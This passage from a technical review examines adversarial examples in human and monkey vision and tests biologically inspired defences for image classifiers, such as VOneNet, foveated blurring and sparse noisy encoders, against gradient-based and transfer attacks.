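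The experiments used different norms. A 224×224 colour image, a common size, has 150,528 pixel values. If each value has 256 levels between 0 and 1, changing every value by one level gives an L2 length of about 1.5, so a change of length 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 levels.

### Perturbations made for ordinary networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on adversarial examples' tendency to transfer between models. They made images that fooled ten networks at once, after adding a layer to the networks that blurs the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Each perturbation had an L-infinity size of 32 levels, which is large enough for people to notice but too small to change what they see in the picture when they have time to look.

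The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. Some pictures had the perturbation added, and others had the same perturbation upside down. The flipped version degrades a picture about as much, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. Accuracy was lower with the upright version for 22 of 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 16 of 24 who sorted spiders from snakes and 23 of 32 who sorted broccoli from cabbage.

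Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the attacker's class more often than chance in all three groups, so the perturbation did more than make the pictures harder to see.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, begin with an experiment that has the same design, number of participants and group sizes, so it is probably the same data and not a replication. In their analysis, errors increased by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. When other participants had unlimited time to sort cats from dogs, the error rates were 13.5 and 8.9 per cent, so some of the effect may come from perturbations covering up useful parts of the picture.

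Their later experiments had no time limit and used changes of 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, with 389 people, the networks had pushed one copy towards one wrong class, such as cat, and the other towards a different wrong class, such as truck. In some blocks of trials participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the copy that looked more like a truck. Someone who always picked the more distorted copy would therefore score 50 per cent.

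With a perturbation of 2 levels, people chose the copy it favoured 52 per cent of the time, and a network that had played no part in making the images did so 85.3 per cent of the time. If both followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, people followed it on 4 per cent of trials and the network on about 71 per cent. The effect on people is real but small. They also made few errors when asked only to name the object, even at 16 levels.

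How much people and networks agree also depends on the test. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a machine would give an adversarial image, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that this agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. This objection applies less to Veerabadran and colleagues' paired copies, because both copies come from the same photograph, though the perturbations may contain such features.

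### Perturbations made on adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, produced much larger effects by changing the network that supplied the gradients. They ran PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on adversarially trained versions, then showed 119 people each resulting image for 200 milliseconds. Participants chose among nine animal categories.

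Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With perturbations of length 30 from a network trained to resist L2 perturbations of length 3, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on seeing the image only very briefly.

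Gaziv and colleagues also tested the images on a separately trained network of the same type. The changes to the images typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as this second network. This is fairer than comparing people with the first network, because the attack used the first network's gradients but had none from people or the second network.

It is debatable whether a length of 30 is small. Gaziv and colleagues chose it because random noise of that length hardly affects people, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) had pointed out in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* that beyond a length of about 20, an attacker can fool people by pasting in a different object. A change of length 30 can alter a patch 86 pixels square, about 15 per cent of the picture, by 0.2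 per pixel value. Some of the altered pictures may therefore contain parts of a second animal, and a person who reports seeing that animal would be correct.

Gaziv and colleagues compared their images with blends of the original and a picture from the target category, under the same limit on the size of the change. The blends had no effect, so the network's changes were far more efficient than blending. But blending spreads the change over the whole picture, so this doesn't rule out that pasting would work as well as the network's changes.

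There is also a theoretical argument that people must have adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues (cited by Veerabadran and colleagues) argue that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images will have them. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel value makes a classifier mislabel 1 per cent of the noisy versions of a picture. A standard result then implies that at least half of the noisy versions are within a distance of 0.2 × 2.33 = 0.47 of an image it mislabels, although the noise has a length of about 78.

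This result applies to any classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image, but people sometimes give different answers. If a person's mistakes are momentary lapses that could happen with any picture, there may be no fixed set of misleading images for an attacker to find. The argument makes human adversarial examples likely, but doesn't show how large the changes to an image would need to be.

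### Neurons in the monkey visual system

Guo and colleagues measured the stability of individual sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. Each site is an electrode that picks up nearby neurons. They defined its sensitivity as

$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \big|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

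where $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered pictures. A sensitivity of 1 means that the worst small change moves the response by one such standard deviation.

They could not calculate the worst change, so they searched for it with a model:

1. Take an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and add a layer that predicts the responses of the 21 recorded sites.
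2. Run PGD on the model to find the changes that should affect each site most.
3. Show the original and altered pictures to the monkey and record the responses.
4. Retrain the model on the recordings and repeat with new pictures the next day.

The attack improved as the model did. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of changes of length 1 grew 2.7 times.

By the end, units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were still about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's. People who compared the altered and original pictures detected changes of length 1 with 51 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Changes with an average length of 4 could make a picture from a site's least preferred category drive the site as strongly as one from its favourite. With changes of length 10, the response averaged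 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for pictures from the favourite category.

Perception can be stable even when individual neurons are not. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 1,000 neurons, and an attacker shifts one of them by three standard deviations. The average moves by 0.003 standard deviations, while independent variation in the neurons already moves it by about 0.03. To change the decision, an attacker would have to shift many neurons in a direction that affects it. Guo and colleagues suggest that either some later stage corrects the errors or primate object recognition is less robust than it seems.

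Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, went on to steer the activity of small groups of IT sites in three macaques. They chose a pattern of activity across about ten sites and used a model to design a separate perturbation of each picture to produce it. The activity moved 2.7 standard deviations on average in the chosen direction, about two and a half times as far as in unwanted directions. One site that produced 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original pictures averaged 514 for the altered ones.

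The altered pictures looked almost unchanged to the researchers. If they look unchanged to the monkeys too, many patterns of IT activity can accompany the same perception. But the experiments did not test what the monkeys perceived, and ten sites are a tiny part of an area with roughly 10 million neurons.

### Attacking a brain without its gradients

Guo and colleagues attacked each network unit in 100 separate runs, with full access to the network's weights, and kept the best result. Researchers don't have this access to the brain, so they have to use images that fool artificial networks or train a substitute model on neural recordings. Testing each perturbation also takes a person's or a monkey's time.

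When one of these attacks succeeds, it shows that a person or neuron is at least that sensitive, but a failed attack shows much less, because a stronger one might still work. The rebuilt SafetyNet, for example, mostly resisted a simple transfer attack but failed against attacks that used better substitute models. Similarly, perturbations made with ordinary networks failed to fool people, which could have been taken as evidence that human vision is robust in general until adversarially trained networks produced more effective perturbations.

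Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues estimated how much imperfect access weakens the attack. They replaced the monkey with a simulated one made of units from their own network. The attacker's model therefore had the right structure, which it does not have for a real brain, and the attacker only had to learn how it mapped to the recorded sites. Even with a training set the size of ImageNet, the ratio of intended to unintended effects was only a fifth of what the model predicted.

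Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, show how much the attacker's choice of target system matters. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagree. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients could not affect it. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels.

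| Classifier or group | Agreement with individual people's answers |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on pictures targeting them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on pictures targeting two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all pictures | 67.3% on average |
| Other people, on all pictures | 81.3% on average |

A classifier did no better than chance when an attack targeted it, but much better when the attack did not. No attack targeted a person, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may have individual weaknesses that remain hidden because targeting one observer is so difficult.

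Unequal access does not explain the whole difference, because the 17 other classifiers were not targets either, yet they agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. But the search used classifiers of the same general kind, so it may have favoured pictures that are hard for such classifiers in general. The pictures also came from an image generator and were not limited to small perturbations, so the experiment measures where people and networks draw class boundaries rather than how well people resist small changes.

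Researchers are trying to narrow the gap in access. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) fits networks to individual people's choices and uses them to make images meant to shift those people's judgements. Fitting a model to an individual raised its accuracy by only about 2 per cent in one experiment. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) applies gradient attacks to a model built from the wiring of a fly's visual system. The attacker has full access to that wiring, but only in the model, not in a living fly. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) similarly attacks models fitted to human brain scans, and notes that the effect of such targeted noise on the brain itself is unknown.

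### How far the evidence supports copying the brain

The best argument for copying biology is that people still recognise objects in pictures that make ordinary networks fail. Something in human vision or experience must account for this, possibly feedback between brain areas, which Elsayed and colleagues suggest may protect people who have time to look. They also suggest that unhurried people may be just as vulnerable, but to different images that feedforward networks cannot produce. Adding feedback to a network would help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

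There is some direct evidence that training networks to match the brain makes them more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) trains networks to classify images while making their internal activations resemble activity in the human visual system. The networks kept more accuracy under PGD when the activity came from later stages of the visual pathway. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that IT sites are far more stable than units in an ordinary network. But the same finding suggests a limit, because a network that perfectly copied the stability of single IT sites would have units no more stable than those of an adversarially trained network.

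Human vision may also be robust because it uses a narrow range of detail. According to *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (2026), human object recognition depends on a band of spatial frequencies about two octaves wide, so the finest detail in the band is about four times as fine as the coarsest. Many networks use a much wider band, which gives an attacker more frequencies to perturb. A designer could restrict a network to the human band, but an attacker who knew this could put the whole perturbation inside it.

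Making a network more robust does not necessarily make it more like a person. Among Reznik and colleagues' 17 additional classifiers, those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more. Adversarially trained networks do predict human responses better, but Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo don't claim that human robustness comes from anything like adversarial training.

The evidence therefore justifies testing designs taken from biology, but a design's biological origin does not prove that it is robust. Copying dendrites or the early visual system into a network also gives an attacker exact gradients, or at least the weights needed to build a good substitute. No experiment has yet tested a brain against an attacker with that kind of access.

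## Do networks that copy the eye and visual cortex resist attack?

VOneNet tests whether biological vision can protect a network by building in a simulation of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Many V1 neurons respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and direction. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet in 2020, in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, after noticing that networks more similar to V1 also resist attack better.

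Researchers compared 30 networks with recordings of 102 macaque V1 neurons responding to 450 images. The better a network explained the neurons' responses, the higher its accuracy under weak PGD attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks, which were the best at both explaining V1 and resisting the attacks. A correlation doesn't show that resembling V1 makes a network robust, so the researchers built a model of V1 into a network and attacked it.

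### How VOneNet works

VOneNet replaces the first block of an ordinary network, such as a ResNet50, with a model of V1. The image passes through four stages:

1. A bank of 512 Gabor filters looks for stripes at every position on a 56-by-56 grid. Physiologists have measured which directions, stripe widths and field sizes V1 neurons prefer, and the designers drew the filters' settings at random from those measurements. Training never changes them.
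2. Half of the channels act as "simple cells", which set negative filter outputs to zero. The other half act as "complex cells", which respond to stripes wherever they lie within the filter's field.
3. Each unit adds random noise to its output.
4. A trainable layer compresses the 512 channels and passes them to the rest of the ordinary network.

A Gabor filter is a striped pattern that fades out towards its edges:

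$$g(u,v) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_u^2}-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_v^2}\Big)\cos(2\pi f u + \phi),$$

where $u$ runs across the stripes and $v$ along them, $f$ is the number of stripes per unit of distance, $\phi$ sets their position, and $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set the size of the field. A complex cell combines two such filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If their outputs are $a$ and $b$, it computes roughly $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. As a matching pattern slides across the field, $a$ and $b$ vary like a cosine and a sine, so the result stays constant.

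The noise imitates the variability of real neurons, whose spike counts vary each time an animal sees the same image. The variance of this count is about equal to its mean, as in a Poisson distribution. VOneNet scales its activations to match macaque neurons, which average 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, and adds Gaussian noise with a variance equal to the activation. For a typical unit, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the activation. The noise is present during training and use.

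### Results against small perturbations

Dapello, Marques and colleagues ran PGD through the whole network, including the V1 model. At each step they averaged ten gradients, a form of EoT, to keep the noise from hiding the direction of attack. They used two L-infinity bounds, 1/1020 and 1/255, or a quarter of a grey level and one level. The largest L2 bound was 0.6, and the largest L1 bound (on the sum of all absolute changes) was 160. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, these L2 and L1 bounds amount to 0.39 and 0.27 levels per pixel value. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file, which rounds each value to a whole level, would remove many of these perturbations.

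VOneNet was compared with an unprotected ResNet50, one adversarially trained with L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255, and one trained on stylised images and adversarially chosen noise. The corruptions in the table come from ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 kinds of ordinary image damage, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

| Network | Clean images | Under attack (average) | Ordinary corruptions |
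|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Noise and stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| VOneNet (ResNet50) | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

VOneNet, which was trained without adversarial examples, did almost as well under attack as the adversarially trained network and was 9 points more accurate on clean images. Dapello, Marques and colleagues emphasise its average over attacks and corruptions, which was the best of the four. Nearly all of its advantage over the plain ResNet50 came from the attacks, since it was only 1.2 points more accurate on corruptions.

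The comparison with adversarial training depends on how small the perturbations were. The adversarially trained network was trained against L-infinity changes four times as large as the largest in the test. Its accuracy fell 10 points between clean and attacked images, while VOneNet's fell 21. If that pattern continues, VOneNet will fall further behind as the perturbations grow.

The attack passed two standard checks, as raising the bound on the perturbation always lowered VOneNet's accuracy, eventually to zero, and using more PGD steps made the attack stronger. But Popovic and colleagues' noisy networks had also passed checks of this kind, so the source of VOneNet's robustness needs a closer look.

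### Filters, noise and the interaction between them

The designers tested which parts mattered by removing or altering one at a time and retraining the network. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the V1 model | Under attack | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings drawn uniformly, not from primate data | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| No filters for fine detail | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
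| No filters for coarse detail | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Removing the noise from VOneNet lowers its accuracy under attack to about 20.5 per cent, only 4 percentage points above the plain ResNet50. Matching the exact distribution of filter settings in the macaque makes no measurable difference under attack.

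Noise is not enough by itself, however. When Dapello, Marques and colleagues added the same kind of noise after the first block of an ordinary ResNet50, without VOneNet's filters, they got less than half of VOneNet's total improvement.

They also trained VOneNet with noise and switched the noise off during the attack, which gave the attacker an exact gradient. More than half of the gain in robustness still remained. Training with noise had evidently made the later layers rely on features that small perturbations hardly change. This is the best evidence that gradient masking does not explain the whole result.

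The ablations also weaken the idea that prompted the work. Versions with and without noise explain the responses of V1 neurons about equally well, but they differ by 30 points under attack. So resemblance to V1, at least by this measure, can't be what makes VOneNet robust. Its designers acknowledge that the relationship is "far from resolved".

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) looked at what the noise does inside the network. If a noisy network processes one image many times, its activations form a cloud of points. Slightly perturbed versions of the image form another cloud. They followed these clouds through the layers of two kinds of robust network. An adversarially trained network keeps the cloud of perturbed versions small. In VOneNet the cloud grows, but for small perturbations it overlaps with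 the cloud from the clean image, so the later layers receive activations that the clean image could also have produced.

To measure the overlap, they trained a support vector machine to tell the two clouds apart. Its accuracy fell as the perturbations shrank or the noise grew. A calculation shows why the protection is limited. Suppose a perturbation shifts one unit's average response by half a standard deviation of its noise. An ideal observer who sees that unit's response once will be right about whether the image was altered 60 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. If the perturbation shifts 100 units by the same amount and their noise is independent, an observer who sees all 100 responses will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. VOneNet's V1 model has about 1.6 million units, so an attacker who can shift many of them slightly can move the activations well outside the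 clean cloud.

Stronger noise hides larger perturbations, but it also makes the network's noisy responses to different classes overlap. In a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack first rose and then fell.

Dapello, Feather and colleagues found the same peak in a network that recognises spoken words from a model of the inner ear's output. At the best noise level, the network did only slightly worse under attack than an adversarially trained version. It also kept a clear advantage when it was trained with noise but attacked without it. The benefit of noise is therefore not specific to vision or to Gabor filters. However, people can often hear the perturbations that fool speech networks.

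### A test at the usual bound

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, put the V1 model in front of a small convolutional network and tested it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, eight times the largest bound in the original VOneNet paper's main L-infinity tests. They attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, averaging ten gradients at each step, and then with the version of AutoAttack for random defences.

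They also replaced the V1 model with a scattering transform, a mathematical technique that physicists use to analyse complex signals. It filters the image with wavelets (short wave patterns of several sizes and directions), takes the size of each response, averages it over a neighbourhood, and repeats the filtering on the result:

$$S(x) = \big|\,|x * \psi_1| * \psi_2\,\big| * \varphi,$$

where $*$ means applying a filter at every position, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ are wavelets, and $\varphi$ is the average. Nobody has to fit the filters to data from monkeys. Su and Kempe followed the transform with Gaussian noise of the same strength for every unit.

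| First stage | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 filters | Neuron-like | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 filters | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Random fixed filters | Neuron-like | 68.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% |
| Scattering transform | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scattering transform | Gaussian, 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Scattering transform | Gaussian, 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
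| Ordinary, with adversarial training | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The V1 model had 9.5 per cent accuracy under PGD, slightly below the 10 per cent expected by chance. With only the filters or only the noise, accuracy was lower still, which agrees with the interaction between the two that VOneNet's designers found.

AutoAttack is meant to be a more demanding test than PGD, and it was for the networks without noise. But PGD left much lower accuracy for every noisy network in the table. Someone who used only AutoAttack would have wrongly concluded that the V1 model was slightly more robust than adversarial training. The lower of the two accuracies is the more reliable figure for each network.

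By that standard, the wavelet-based scattering transform with noise beat the monkey-based model. It reached 24.8 per cent, close to the adversarially trained network's 26.2 per cent, but its clean accuracy was 12 points lower. With weaker noise, its clean accuracy was nearly as high as that network's, but its accuracy under attack was 5 points lower.

The contrast between physics and biology is also smaller than the title suggests. The wavelets usually used for this transform are nearly the same as Gabor filters, and taking the magnitude of their response is the same operation as a complex cell's $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The scattering transform adds averaging and a second round of filtering. It cannot increase the L2 length of a perturbation, which may help, but the network after it can still amplify the perturbation. Without noise, the network with the scattering transform was no more robust than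 an ordinary network.

Su and Kempe also argue that the V1 model depends on its carefully fitted noise, because Gaussian noise of constant strength gave it no robustness. The strength of the noise may be a better explanation. In their notation the neuron-like noise is

$$\mathrm{sto}(z) = z + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathcal{N}\big(0,\; |a z + b|\big), \qquad a = 0.35,\quad b = 0.07,$$

where $z$ is a unit's activation and the second argument of $\mathcal{N}$ is the variance. A silent unit ($z = 0$) gets noise with a standard deviation of √0.07/0.35 = 0.76, and a unit with an activation of 1 gets 1.85. The constant noise they tried on the V1 filters had a standard deviation of at most 0.35, less than half of what even a silent unit gets from the neuron-like noise. Dapello, Feather and colleagues had found that Gaussian noise matched to the V1 model's average response worked about as well on ImageNet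 as the Poisson-like kind.

### Closer copies of biology and ordinary corruptions

Two later studies made the biological model more exact, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary corruptions. Both used Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 classes, and removed the noise that accounts for most of VOneNet's resistance to attack.

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, compared V1 filters whose settings were drawn from primate data with filters whose settings were drawn uniformly from the same range. The primate version did better on all 15 kinds of corruption. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 7.85 per cent higher, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet18's, and switching to uniform settings lowered it by 8.72 per cent. In the uniform version, small filters tuned to very fine detail,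 which are rare in real V1, had an outsized influence on the later layers.

The title's claim that matching V1 is "necessary" therefore concerns image corruptions such as blur and fog. The only direct evidence on attacks is the VOneNet ablation, where uniform settings changed accuracy by 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of 0.8 points.

*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) added a model of the stages before V1, which are the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex. The model's first layer adjusts to local brightness by subtracting the average of the surrounding area and dividing by that average. The next layer compares a small central spot with its surroundings, in three colour channels and one colourless channel. In the colourless channel, a further layer divides the result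 by the local contrast.

Adding both the retinal model and the V1 filters to a ResNet18 raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 22.0 to 26.0 per cent and lowered its clean accuracy from 58.0 to 55.7 per cent. Adding the retinal model alone raised accuracy on corrupted images to 24.7 per cent. The two stages seem to help in different ways, since the gain from both was larger than the gain from either alone.

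These gains may not carry over to attacks, because the brightness adjustment could help an attacker. In a bright area with an average of 0.8, changing one pixel by 8/255, or 0.031, changes the adjusted value by 0.04. In a dark area with an average of 0.1, the same change shifts it by 0.31, about eight times as much. An attacker who has the model can concentrate on pixels in dark areas. Later layers might learn to discount such changes, but only a white-box test would show whether they do.

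### A sparse, noisy encoder

VOneNet's designers wanted an accurate model of V1 and found that it was robust. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, started from the attacker's bound and borrowed features of biological vision that should help to block a perturbation before it reaches the classifier. On CIFAR-10, their encoder treats each 4-by-4 patch of the image as follows:

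1. Compare the patch with a dictionary of 500 patterns. The patch has only 48 pixel values, so many different combinations of patterns can describe it. The encoder learns the dictionary from clean images without labels.
2. Keep the 50 strongest matches and set the rest to zero, as neighbouring neurons inhibit one another.
3. Drop each of the 50 at random with a probability of 95 per cent, as unreliable synapses might. On average 2.5 remain.
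4. Set weak matches to zero, and keep only the sign of the others, multiplied by a fixed constant for each pattern.

A second network, the decoder, turns this code back into an output the size of the original image, and an ordinary classifier labels that output. The system runs each image through the random encoder ten times and averages the results.

The threshold in step 4 comes with a guarantee. If a pattern $d$ matches a patch $x$ with strength $d^\top x$, a perturbation $e$ within the bound $\varepsilon$ can change the match by at most

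$$|d^\top e| \le \varepsilon\,\|d\|_1,$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in the pattern. The encoder sets the threshold at three times this limit. Take a pattern of length 1 whose 48 entries are all the same size. Its sum is √48, or 6.9, so at 8/255 an attacker can change the match by 0.22, and the threshold is 0.65. A match of 0.7 can fall to 0.48, which the encoder sets to zero, but it can never become negative. The attacker can therefore switch patterns on or off but cannot reverse them, and the encoder will probably drop any pattern the attacker switches on.

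Bakiskan and colleagues designed several attacks on their own defence, using BPDA to get past the quantiser and averaging 40 gradients at each step. The best white-box attack left the defence with 61.28 per cent accuracy, compared with 42.05 per cent for an adversarially trained network with the same classifier. But a transfer attack cut the defence's accuracy to 39.53 per cent. To build it, they trained a copy of the system whose decoder learned to reproduce the original image. They could then treat the encoder and decoder as if they left the image unchanged, and take the gradient straight from the classifier.

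A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign of masked gradients, and the ablations show where the masking occurs:

| Version of the encoder | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without thresholds and quantising | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without keeping only the strongest matches | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

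Quantising added almost 23 points under the white-box attack, but less than 2 when each version was judged by whichever attack was stronger against it. Most of its apparent benefit came from hiding the gradient, as in SafetyNet. When random dropping was removed, the white-box attack hardly worked, but the transfer attack succeeded on more images than before. The most useful feature was keeping only the strongest matches, which added about 16 points.

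Even so, 39.53 per cent is close to what adversarial training achieved, and the encoder and classifier were trained only on clean images. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, the encoder kept 65.45 per cent accuracy at 8/255, compared with 53.32 per cent for adversarial training. Imagenette has fewer than 10,000 training images, which may have held adversarial training back. Better attacks could lower all of these figures. The drop from 61 to 39 per cent came from a different idea for the attack, not more computing power, and Bakiskan and colleagues call for more research on attacks designed for defences like theirs.

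### Retinal sampling and fixations

An ordinary network processes every part of an image at the same resolution. The eye sees fine detail only around the point it is looking at (the fixation point), because the light-sensitive cones are most tightly packed at the centre of the retina. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) built this into networks in two ways.

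Their "retinal fixations" model resamples the image, taking many pixels near the fixation point and fewer further away. Their "cortical fixations" model imitates V1 neurons, which look at areas of several sizes. It cuts out squares of 40, 80, 160 and 240 pixels around the fixation point, shrinks them all to 40 by 40 and processes them in separate branches. During training the fixation point is random. In use, each model looks at the same five points and averages the logits. (A later ensemble, inspired by the eye's tiny involuntary movements, or microsaccades, also combines several views of one image.)

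Averaging over views can itself help, so the tests included a baseline that averages an ordinary network's predictions over five ordinary crops. On clean ImageNet pictures, the retinal model scored 62.90 per cent, above both the baseline (61.28 per cent) and an ordinary ResNet-18 (59.46 per cent), so retinal sampling did not reduce accuracy. The cortical model scored 56.32 per cent.

Under PGD, the two models beat the better baseline by 0 to 30 points at L-infinity bounds up to 0.02, or about five grey levels. At larger bounds they made no significant difference, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy was close to zero at 0.05. Adversarial training did better throughout. Most attacks used only five steps, but using 20 hardly changed the improvement.

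For a given fixation point, resampling is deterministic and has no steps that block the gradient, and Reddy and colleagues passed the full gradient through it. The benefit at small perturbation bounds is therefore unlikely to come from gradient masking. The attacker has to find one perturbation that works for five different views, which seems to be harder when the perturbation must be small and easy when it can be larger.

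### R-Blur

Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, suggest that people are robust because they constantly see most of the world in low quality. Their transform, R-Blur, keeps every pixel position but degrades the picture away from the fixation point. It first adds Gaussian noise and makes a colour copy and a grey copy of the image. It then estimates how sharp vision would be at each pixel, based on the pixel's distance from the fixation point $(x_f, y_f)$:

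$$e = \frac{\max(|x-x_f|,\,|y-y_f|)}{W},$$

where $W$ is the width of the visual field. Taking the larger of the two distances produces square zones, which are quick to process. R-Blur blurs each pixel with a Gaussian whose width is $0.05\,W(1-D)$, where $D$ is the estimated sharpness. In a field 224 pixels wide, a sharpness of 0.5 gives a blur of 5.6 pixels. Finally, it mixes the two copies, giving the grey one more weight further from the fixation point.

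Blurring removes many ordinary perturbations. A Gaussian blur of 5.6 pixels averages the equivalent of about 390 pixels, so it shrinks a perturbation with random signs roughly twentyfold. But an attacker who knows about the blur can change all the pixels in an area in the same direction, and this smooth change passes through almost intact. R-Blur limits which patterns an attacker can use but not how large a change reaches the network, so its benefit can be measured only by attacking through the transform.

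Shah and Raj trained ResNets on images with random fixation points and viewing distances. At test time, a model that predicts where people look chooses five fixation points. They attacked the networks with 25 steps of Auto-PGD, the form of PGD that AutoAttack uses, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Ecoset, a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

The R-Blur networks were 12 to 25 points more accurate than a standard ResNet on images altered by attacks or ordinary corruptions. Under attack, they did up to 15 points better than networks with VOneNet's V1 model and up to 33 points better than networks with retinal sampling. Removing the blur or restoring the colour reduced the benefit. Networks adversarially trained at a bound of 0.008, or two grey levels, resisted attacks better than R-Blur, but on ordinary corruptions R-Blur did up to 7 points better on average.

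They checked for masked gradients in three ways: keeping the noise fixed across runs, running the attack for up to 100 steps, and averaging gradients over many runs. Increasing the number of steps beyond 25 lowered accuracy only slightly. With the noise and fixation points fixed, blurring, removing colour and mixing are all linear operations, so an attacker can compute their gradients exactly, and the transform itself is unlikely to mask them. However, the fixation points depend on the image, and an attacker might also try to shift them to an unhelpful part of the picture.

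Shah and Raj also provide evidence that depends on no attack. In randomised smoothing, a network labels many noisy copies of an image and answers with the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies get that label, then no perturbation with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, for example, $R$ is 0.32. R-Blur's accuracy under this guarantee was close to that of networks trained specifically for randomised smoothing, and sometimes higher. No future attack can reduce the guaranteed part. It is small, however, since a length of 0.32 spread over a 224-by-224 picture is only a fifth of a grey level per pixel value.

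### Comparing the defences

The table shows the lowest accuracy under the attacks described above, and includes adversarially trained networks from the same studies for comparison. Bounds are L-infinity unless noted otherwise.

| Defence | Data | Clean accuracy | Bound | Strongest attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOneNet (Dapello, Marques and colleagues) | ImageNet | 71.7% | Up to 1/255, with small L2 and L1 bounds | PGD, 10 averaged gradients | 51.1% (average over attacks) |
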